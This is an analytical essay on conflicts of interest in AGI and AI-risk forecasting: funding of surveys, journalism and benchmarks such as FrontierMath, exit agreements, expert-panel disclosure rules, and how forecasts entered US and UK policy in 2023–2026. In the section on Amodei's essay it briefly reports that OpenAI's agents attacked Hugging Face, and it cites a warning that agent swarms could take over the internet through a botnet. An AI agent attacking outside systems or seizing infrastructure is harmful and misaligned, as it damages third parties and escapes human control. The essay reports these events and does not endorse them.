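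The models didn't simply copy the published answer to the question. The median published answer was 5% in 2023, and AI Impacts didn't publish the later 10% until September 2026. Half of the models had come out before 5 March 2026, too early to have been trained on it, and newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones. The models' 10% could have come from the loss-of-control question, from years of articles and talks about "half of AI researchers", or from a rough average of everything people have written on the subject. Kauk suggests testing whether published estimates matter by leaving them out of a model's training data and asking again.

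The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Kauk thinks more capable models may judge the risk better, but price is a crude measure of capability. Nearly all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause (88% of answers), whereas only a fifth of the Cybernews researchers chose misaligned AI as their biggest worry for the next decade. The questions differ, but someone who asks a chatbot what experts fear could still get a distorted picture.

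### Money inside journalism

Newsrooms have financial ties to both sides of the argument about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a US non-profit, pays for reporters to work at established outlets, and its donors have included Open Philanthropy. An obvious objection is that a foundation worried about catastrophic risk is helping to pay for news about it. Tarbell says the host newsrooms control the stories and donors have no say in them.

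That reply may be true, but it is about what reporters write. Such a fellowship is meant to produce more journalism about AI, so it probably affects how many stories appear. It could also affect which reporters specialise in the subject, if people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply. A list of donors doesn't show whether the fellowship changes which forecasts reporters quote.

AI companies pay publishers more directly through licensing deals. OpenAI has signed deals to use articles from the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp, Vox Media and The Atlantic, among others. When Vox Media and The Atlantic announced theirs in May 2024, unions representing their journalists complained that management had told them too little. The Atlantic published Damon Beres's *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, which criticized the magazine's deal, and said that its editorial staff work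 independently of the business side. The New York Times has the opposite conflict of interest, since it sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission.

Vox's coverage of OpenAI is a small test of whether such a deal silences reporters. Less than two weeks before Vox Media announced its agreement, Vox revealed the exit terms that had put departing OpenAI employees' shares at risk, including Kokotajlo's. The story embarrassed OpenAI while the two companies were presumably negotiating, which is evidence against crude interference. But it reveals little about subtler effects, such as a story that an editor never commissions.

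A better test would compare how each publisher's AI coverage changed after its deal with how coverage changed over the same period at similar publishers that didn't sign one. If the publishers with deals shifted more towards quoting company sources, or towards reporting earlier AGI dates or lower risks, the deals would be a likely cause. Without such a comparison, the deals' influence on articles is only a reasonable suspicion.

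There is better evidence that the payments affect what chatbots pass on. IPPR (2026), a British think tank, found that AI companies pay some news outlets and prioritise their work, use other outlets' work for free, and leave out those that block access. In IPPR's tests, the BBC did not appear in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini. A licensing deal could therefore change which reports about AGI people see, even if the articles themselves stay the same.

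## Disclosure of funding, shareholdings and affiliations

To judge a forecaster's financial incentive, readers need to know roughly what share of the forecaster's wealth is in an AI company and when they can sell it. Job title and salary aren't enough, because two engineers at the same company may earn the same salary even though one joined early and holds shares worth several million dollars and the other started last month. The sale date matters because someone who can sell this year gains from excitement this year, while someone who has to wait ten years gains more from the company's lasting success.

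The amount of a grant, its renewal date and the funder's role all matter. A donor who chose the questions or saw the results first has more influence than one who only paid. Readers would also want to know about any agreement that limits what the forecaster can say. Public commitments matter too, because someone who has written a book or founded a campaign around an early AGI date would find it embarrassing to change their mind. These commitments are usually easy to look up.

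### What forecasters tell their readers

| Forecast or evidence | Funders | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2025 journal version | Names two | Gives authors' affiliations |
| LEAP working paper, 2025 | Names Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls | Gives authors' affiliations, groups panellists by type of work |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark | Has named OpenAI since December 2024 | Describes OpenAI's access to the problems |
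| *AI 2027* | Names no donors in the scenario | Describes authors' careers, including Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Does not apply | Says he runs Anthropic, doesn't mention his shares |

The LEAP funding statement gives no amounts and doesn't describe the donors' role. Donors' own records sometimes show the amount, as with Open Philanthropy's $345,000 grant to AI Impacts. Ezra Karger, one of the LEAP authors, works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, so Murphy and colleagues also state that their views aren't necessarily those of the Federal Reserve. Such a disclaimer protects the employer but doesn't show whether the employer influences the author.

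Amodei's essay suggested that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which would presumably make his Anthropic shares more valuable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces his personal gain from a high share price, though he may care just as much about what the donations could achieve.

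In a survey, the authors' interests matter less than the respondents'. Grace and colleagues give an affiliation for each of the AI Impacts paper's nine authors, but its forecast dates came from 2,778 respondents. Even rough information about respondents can be useful. Murphy and colleagues compared forecasts from LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff over the first three waves, and found that the differences were small and rarely statistically significant. The policy staff, about a third of the panel, therefore probably didn't shift its medians much. However, those waves covered AI progress, science and adoption rather than extinction, and the comparison didn't separate out people with shares in AI companies.

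### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of about 300 very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch's paper didn't mention the company. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. No earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch revised the paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

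In January 2025 an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had supplied problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI lab was paying, and it hadn't named the lab. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six major contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

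OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more than its funding. It owned the problems and had most of the solutions, so it could in principle have trained o3 on them. Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to. Epoch arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems, which would let it check whether OpenAI's models did suspiciously well on the others.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, with more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that the company cheated. But most people had heard the 25% figure months before anyone outside OpenAI could check it.

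Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors about OpenAI's role, which it now describes alongside the benchmark. It also promised to give clearer information about funding and data access at the start of future projects. When it built a harder tier of about 50 problems, it withheld 20 of them from OpenAI.

Forecasters use benchmark results as evidence, and LEAP asked its panellists to predict FrontierMath scores. An academic who moved her AGI date earlier because of o3's FrontierMath score could truthfully have declared no conflict of interest, even though the test belonged to the company with the highest score. A forecast therefore needs a funding statement for its main evidence as well as a list of the forecaster's own interests.

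### Exit agreements at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and that those who signed couldn't even reveal that the agreement existed. A former employee who signed and later gave a reassuring estimate of AI risk could not have told readers about the restriction without breaking the agreement, even if a disclosure form had asked about it.

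When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which put his vested shares (those he had already earned) at risk. The New York Times valued them at about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the threat to do so. In response, Vox published company documents with similar terms and Altman's signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise.

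OpenAI also had leverage over former staff through its control of share sales. Its shares didn't trade publicly, so former staff could usually sell them only when the company organised a sale, and the leaked documents allowed it to exclude people. OpenAI later said it would treat current and former staff alike in these sales. If it keeps to that, former staff have less reason to stay quiet, but those who own shares still have an interest in the company's success. A "former OpenAI researcher" may have a larger financial stake in OpenAI than a new employee.

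In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, which asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company. This protection does not extend to employees who tell a newspaper when they expect AGI.

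NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested. People who resign normally lose unvested shares, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic tried to silence him. But he did give up some of his financial interest in the company, whereas Kokotajlo could keep his shares once OpenAI backed down.

### The UN's scientific panel

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the opportunities and risks of AI. An early draft of the panel's rules by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. It no longer mentions potential and perceived conflicts, but still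 covers financial, professional and personal interests that "may affect impartiality or independence".

The rules don't require anyone to publish these declarations, or a member with a conflict to withdraw from a discussion. They do ask for donations to the panel to be public. So when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, readers could learn more about who funded the panel than about who funded its members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders but gave no amounts, conditions or declarations from members. They say these omissions aren't evidence of capture.

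In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed. He also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems. LawZero's early donors included Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. The page doesn't list LawZero's donors, so readers have to find these indirect ties to OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. It isn't clear whether the ties influence Bengio, or in which direction. Both donors worry about AI risk and might welcome a high estimate of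 it, but an investor in Anthropic might also prefer that the panel didn't criticise the company.

Other members have more direct ties. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* identifies Joëlle Barral as a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a Microsoft scientist. Four days before Ahmed's article appeared, a reporter asked Barral about Coxon's warning, and she replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Google may well have liked that answer, but her employer isn't needed to explain her view, since the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, also criticised apocalyptic language at the event, and Bengio warned against "shouting very loudly".

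The UN's FAQ on the panel argues that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial, but an employee who serves in a personal capacity still gets a salary from their employer. The FAQ also says the UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. This should protect the panel from political pressure, but it leaves open who would act on a serious conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and left the panel's procedures undefined.

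In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) objects that Bengio's arrangements with the British government may each have been properly governed without anyone checking how they fit together. Bengio chaired the government's international report on AI safety. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 non-competitive contract for Mila, the institute he founded. He also joined the advisory board of a funding programme that supports a project he leads.

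### Rules at conferences and on other expert bodies

AI conferences mostly use conflict declarations to keep peer review fair. Authors list their employers and recent collaborators so that the conference doesn't ask a colleague to review their paper. NeurIPS also tells authors to declare both funding for the work and related financial interests outside it. Because reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote the paper, authors add this statement only to the final version, when it can't affect whether the paper is accepted.

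AI Impacts could improve its surveys by matching respondents' answers to the funding they declared in their NeurIPS papers, then removing the names. That would show whether academics with company money give different forecasts, without adding a question to the survey. The match would miss any money that an author failed to declare.

The EU has stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises on enforcing its AI Act. The European Commission (2025) says the panel's experts should be independent of any company that provides AI systems, which would presumably exclude Barral and Tadesse. The Act also requires each expert to publish a declaration of interests. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish civil liberties group ICCL argues that this is still too weak, because AI companies have spent so much on think tanks and universities that the Commission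 can't "actively manage" the resulting conflicts. If ICCL is right, excluding company employees still allows many people who depend on company money onto the panel. But excluding everyone with a company grant could make it hard to fill the panel, which may have up to 60 experts, according to the European Commission.

Other official bodies differ mainly in who can see the declarations. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps the forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

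The IPCC's experience shows the weakness of confidential review. In March 2026 its committee reported no conflicts among its next assessment's authors. In September, a Guardian investigation of one working group's 223 lead authors found 20 cases of strong concern, according to the National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. One author had worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco since 2022, but the IPCC listed him under Imperial College London, where he was an honorary fellow. A rule that requires AI panel members to disclose an affiliation, but not who pays their salary, would allow the same omission.

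A disclosure form that covers only jobs, shares and research grants would miss other benefits, such as prizes. Bosmann-Delzon reports in *En el IPCC, el regalo envenenado del petróleo malasio para una copresidenta* that a co-chair of the same working group accepted an environmental prize in 2024 from a trust founded by Shell, Petronas and ExxonMobil. Earlier winners received 500,000 ringgit, about €109,000.

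### Whether disclosure improves judgement

Disclosure can backfire, although it is meant to let people correct for bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had a closer look, advised them. The researchers paid some advisers when the estimates were accurate and others when the estimates were high, and told some of the estimators about the second arrangement.

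| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. The estimators became more suspicious, but they corrected for only $2.67 of the increase, so their estimates rose by $1.33. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the suspicion they expected, or may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

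The experiment probably overstates the problem for AGI forecasts. Its advisers were anonymous and would never see the estimators again, whereas a researcher who exaggerates can lose the respect of colleagues. But the estimators knew that the advisers wanted high numbers, while someone who reads a lab employee's estimate of extinction risk may not know which answer would suit the lab. If the employee says 10% and bias could have raised or lowered the figure by a factor of 1.4, the neutral estimate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. Disclosure should then make the reader less certain without changing their best guess.

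Readers can also discount a source too heavily because of its funding. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the trials' quality and funding source. The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. They marked down company-funded trials whether or not the methods were good. A reader who dismisses every forecast from a lab or safety organisation would make the same mistake.

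Readers may not correct for disclosed conflicts of interest at all. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal covering 1,480 manuscripts, in which they showed authors' conflict declarations to a random half of the reviewers and found no detectable difference in ratings. So letting NeurIPS reviewers see funding statements might not change much either.

The best argument for disclosure is that it can deter people from accepting conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, and gave better advice as a result. This suggests that disclosure works better for optional ties, such as a consultancy or a gift of shares, than for a salary that someone can't easily give up. If Epoch had been obliged to name FrontierMath's funder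 from the start, it would have had to reject OpenAI's secrecy clause or turn down the money.

### Recusal, mixed funding and checks on the forecasts themselves

Recusal suits expert panels better than surveys. The UN panel could ask Barral to stay out of its assessment of Google's models and still use her knowledge elsewhere. But an AGI date is a single judgement, so a survey can't use part of a lab employee's answer. Survey organisers could instead publish the median with and without respondents who own shares in AI companies, so that readers can see how much, if at all, shareholders' answers change the result.

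A cap on company members is a compromise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each UN working group. If a group of 30 took the median of its members' forecasts, each company member who gave an extreme answer could move it by half a place in the ranking of the other 27, so three who leaned the same way could move it by only one and a half places. But the UN panel writes an agreed text, and one persuasive or stubborn member can affect a text much more than they could affect a median.

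Tucker and colleagues propose pooled funding for the panel, so that no government can link its donation to a particular result. Pooling would make it harder for one donor to threaten to withdraw over an unwelcome forecast, but it wouldn't stop donors who share a worldview from funding the same questions. For AGI surveys, a better mix would include donors who disagree, such as an AI company and a safety foundation, and both would approve the questions before anyone answers them.

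Pre-registration means publishing the questions, sampling method and planned analysis before collecting any data. This would make it hard for a sponsor to suppress an unwelcome survey or choose the most convenient average afterwards. It doesn't prevent a biased choice of questions, but it makes that choice visible. Open data lets outsiders check the analysis, as Adamczewski did when he recalculated the AI Impacts dates. Detailed financial data would be harder to release, since a job, a country and a large shareholding might together identify someone. A survey could instead publish shareholdings in broad bands.

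Scoring forecasts doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. If shareholders give an average probability of 60% to a set of milestones and only 40% of them happen, those forecasts were 20 points too high on average, whatever the reason. Distinguishing a 10-point bias from luck takes roughly 100 independent questions, each about as likely to resolve yes as no. LEAP could reach 100 questions long before anyone can score an AGI date, but it would need more in practice because many AI milestones depend on the same underlying progress.

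## How expert forecasts enter policy debate

Officials often look for expert support after they have decided what to do, so politicians can quote a forecast without changing any plan. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps for large-scale biological attacks. In December 2026, Congress still had no clear consensus on what an AI safety law should contain, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

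Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they can't see from a bare probability how their own choices would change the outcome. They recommend agreeing in advance on what would trigger a rethink, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Triggers would also make influence on policy easier to trace, because outsiders would know which evidence had prompted a government to review its plans.

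### Evidence that a forecast changed a decision

| Route | Shows that someone cited a forecast | Would show that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Hearing transcript | Drafts of a bill from before and after the hearing |
| Official scientific report | Quotations in speeches and strategies | Internal papers that chose a different option because of its findings |
| Open letter | Ministers' public replies | Dated advice that changed after the letter |
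| Seconded staff | Briefing notes | The office's position before the adviser arrived, and the adviser's edits |
| Lobbying | Published proposals, meeting records | New wording in a bill that matches a company's private submission |
| Campaign money | Advertisements | Votes by similar legislators who did and didn't face the spending |

Most of the documents in the last column are private, so outsiders usually have to infer influence from timing. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint came a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. A bipartisan draft bill appeared at about the same time. OpenAI may have influenced that bill in earlier conversations, but the blueprint was published too late to be evidence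 of that.

Company leaders also give their forecasts directly to heads of government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. A top concern of the foreign policy experts in the Council's survey was regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

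### The 2023 extinction statement and the UK summit

The British government had begun to act on advanced AI before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. In April it committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI models. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed risks including "existential threats" with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all of whom then signed the statement. Eight days after the statement was published, the government announced the first global summit on AI safety.

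When the statement came out, Sunak said that people would be concerned by reports comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that the government was looking at it very carefully. He quoted the statement in a speech that October, a week before the summit. In the same speech he said that some experts thought the danger would never materialise, that people shouldn't lose sleep over it, and that Britain wouldn't rush to regulate. He also had a national motive, as he had said in June that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation.

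Sunak's own words therefore show that the statement helped him justify the summit, but he might have held one without it. The private meeting on 24 May may have mattered more than the statement. Cabinet papers from April to June 2023 could settle this, but British governments normally keep such papers closed for 20 years.

The statement was also a poor guide to what experts forecast, because it contained no date or probability. People who put the risk of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign. Scientists and company leaders could therefore easily agree on the statement, and a government could easily cite it in support of almost any level of action.

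### A range of speeds instead of an AGI date

Governments at the summit backed a shared scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, published in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, gave no central date for AGI. It said experts variously thought AI capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. It also reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be severe.

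The second edition, from February 2026, considers it plausible that progress through 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

A range like this is harder to manipulate than a median. Adding ten company employees to a survey could move its median date, but it wouldn't change a range that already included their view. The writers still have to decide which views are credible enough to include, though, and readers can't tell whether "extremely rapidly" represents half the field or a twentieth. Ministers can also cite whichever end of the range supports the policy they want, whether that is waiting or taking emergency powers.

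The range is better suited to contingency planning. A government could ask what it would need in place under each of the three paths to 2030, without deciding which is most likely. But governments are not obliged to do this, and the International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, by design. Less than two weeks after its first edition appeared, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

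### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day, the number had passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter's loose forecast was that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development deliberately, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

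Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints a count of the letter's signatures, with 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind. These were about 10%, 3% and 2% of the staff that LinkedIn listed for each. Anthropic had about a fifth of the three companies' employees but supplied half of their signatures. The count doesn't show what a typical employee believes, because some of the 96% who didn't sign may have disagreed and others may never have seen the letter. Still, concern extended to very senior people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao.

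Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so the signatories weren't defying their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had already discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Signing was therefore much less of a sacrifice than resigning, and is weaker evidence of sincerity. Any White House paper that credited the letter might also have been repeating what Altman had said in private.

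The letter made Daniel Kokotajlo more optimistic that governments and companies would choose a careful path, largely because so many insiders had signed it.

### Amodei's essay and what each company had at stake

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further on 12 September by calling for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that he had seen little point in one in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He said he changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

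He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a deal with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support.

The companies had different interests in a slowdown. The gains and losses in the table are plausible incentives, not motives that anyone has admitted.

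| Company | Position | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the slowdown | Protects its lead, builds trust before a share sale | Later products, more outside scrutiny |
| OpenAI | Endorsed the letter, agreed to evaluators | Shared rules after the Hugging Face attack | Sales from faster releases |
| xAI | Few or no signatures on the letter, but Musk backed the essay | Time to catch up | A slower return on its investment |
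| Nvidia | Chief executive Jensen Huang dismissed the risks as overblown | Little, unless a slowdown headed off stricter rules | Chip sales |

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. He doesn't think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

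The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports replies to the warnings from Donald Trump and his former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks. Trump called the warnings "a hoax", argued that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. Sacks made nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei wanted rules to hold back newer rivals. He added that any worried company could slow down without permission, and that AI companies feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. A rule is unlikely to both bankrupt a company and protect it from competition, so at least one of the two men was probably wrong about its effects. Sacks's point about liability is stronger, because fear of lawsuits would give a company a selfish reason to want a shared slowdown.

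China's state-run Global Times saw a different commercial motive, describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The accusation had some basis, since Amodei backed export controls on advanced chips. Nate Soares, by contrast, thought the employees' letter was too soft because it obscured the possibility that AI destroys civilisation.

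### What the White House accord included

On 29 September, 15 days after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Musk and Huang. The Associated Press names Altman instead of Brockman as OpenAI's signatory. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but didn't sign.

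The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

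In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The comparison is partly fair, but an outside auditor needn't have an employee's access, and none of the four commitments limits the speed of development. The government did agree with China on an incident hotline, a small part of his third step. The companies' warnings may therefore have influenced what Trump was willing to sign, but they didn't change his position on the pace of development.

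The timing fits other explanations too. The hacks had alarmed the public, the midterm elections were five weeks away, and a voluntary accord might have helped avoid stricter rules. Dated drafts of the accord would help separate these explanations. If outside auditors first appeared in a draft after 12 September, Amodei's essay would be a likely reason.

His influence may be easier to trace in legislation. In November he proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. The same month, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. These additions appear to turn a forecast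 of self-improving AI into a legal duty. But Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, so Trahan had less need to compromise with Republicans.

Senator Bernie Sanders cited experts more openly when he called AI a national emergency. He wants to ban superintelligence permanently, and told the Senate that many of the most knowledgeable people say we can't control it. He had distrusted technology billionaires for years, so expert warnings may have affected how strict a policy he supported more than which side he took.

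### Fellows in congressional offices

Funders can also reach policymakers by paying for their staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped launch with nearly $3 million, was paying fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said fellows shouldn't work on laws in which their funder has an interest. They also feared that the fellows would lead lawmakers to focus on distant catastrophes and licensing rules.

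Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and chose fellows with a range of views. That makes direct control over fellows' views less likely, but the funding, like Open Philanthropy's grants for surveys and journalism, could still make AI a higher policy priority.

In December 2023 Politico reported that another programme, supported by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, had placed six AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Any objection that outside funding compromises a fellow's advice applies to both programmes.

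Neither report showed that a fellow changed a vote or a bill. Offices that request an AI fellow are presumably more interested in AI already, so a fair study would compare the bills and hearings of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that requested one and narrowly missed out.

### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

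| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Investor Marc Andreessen and other technology leaders | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Race involving Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

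Both networks depend heavily on AI money, so describing the contest as industry against safety would be misleading. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed Leading the Future. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that he and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns. OpenAI endorsed a letter about slowing AI while its president funded opponents of strict rules. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to the network in September.

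Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in June. He said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's analysis of campaign records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), put the two networks' combined spending on Bores's race at $21.3 million. Sledge also found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this routing broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to Sledge's request for comment.

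The win rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Its riskier picks lost, including the South Carolina senator Darline Graham. Two linked committees spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the election "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Zac Moffatt, Leading the Future's strategist, had defended the network's spending as support for innovation and for policies that protect workers and families. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, accused the network of trying to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety.

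Intimidation would discourage legislators from discussing AGI without changing anyone's forecast. A legislator who privately expects AGI by 2030 could still avoid the subject after watching opponents spend $8 million against Bores. Researchers could test this by checking whether state legislators who planned to run for Congress proposed fewer AI bills after his defeat, compared with colleagues without such plans.

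### Whether risk warnings lead to rules that favour incumbents

The companies' own statements give some support to Sacks's charge. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing system for the most capable models. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Compliance costs can also hurt small firms more than large ones. In a hypothetical example, a $20 million audit would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, and a company with $100 million in revenue 20%.

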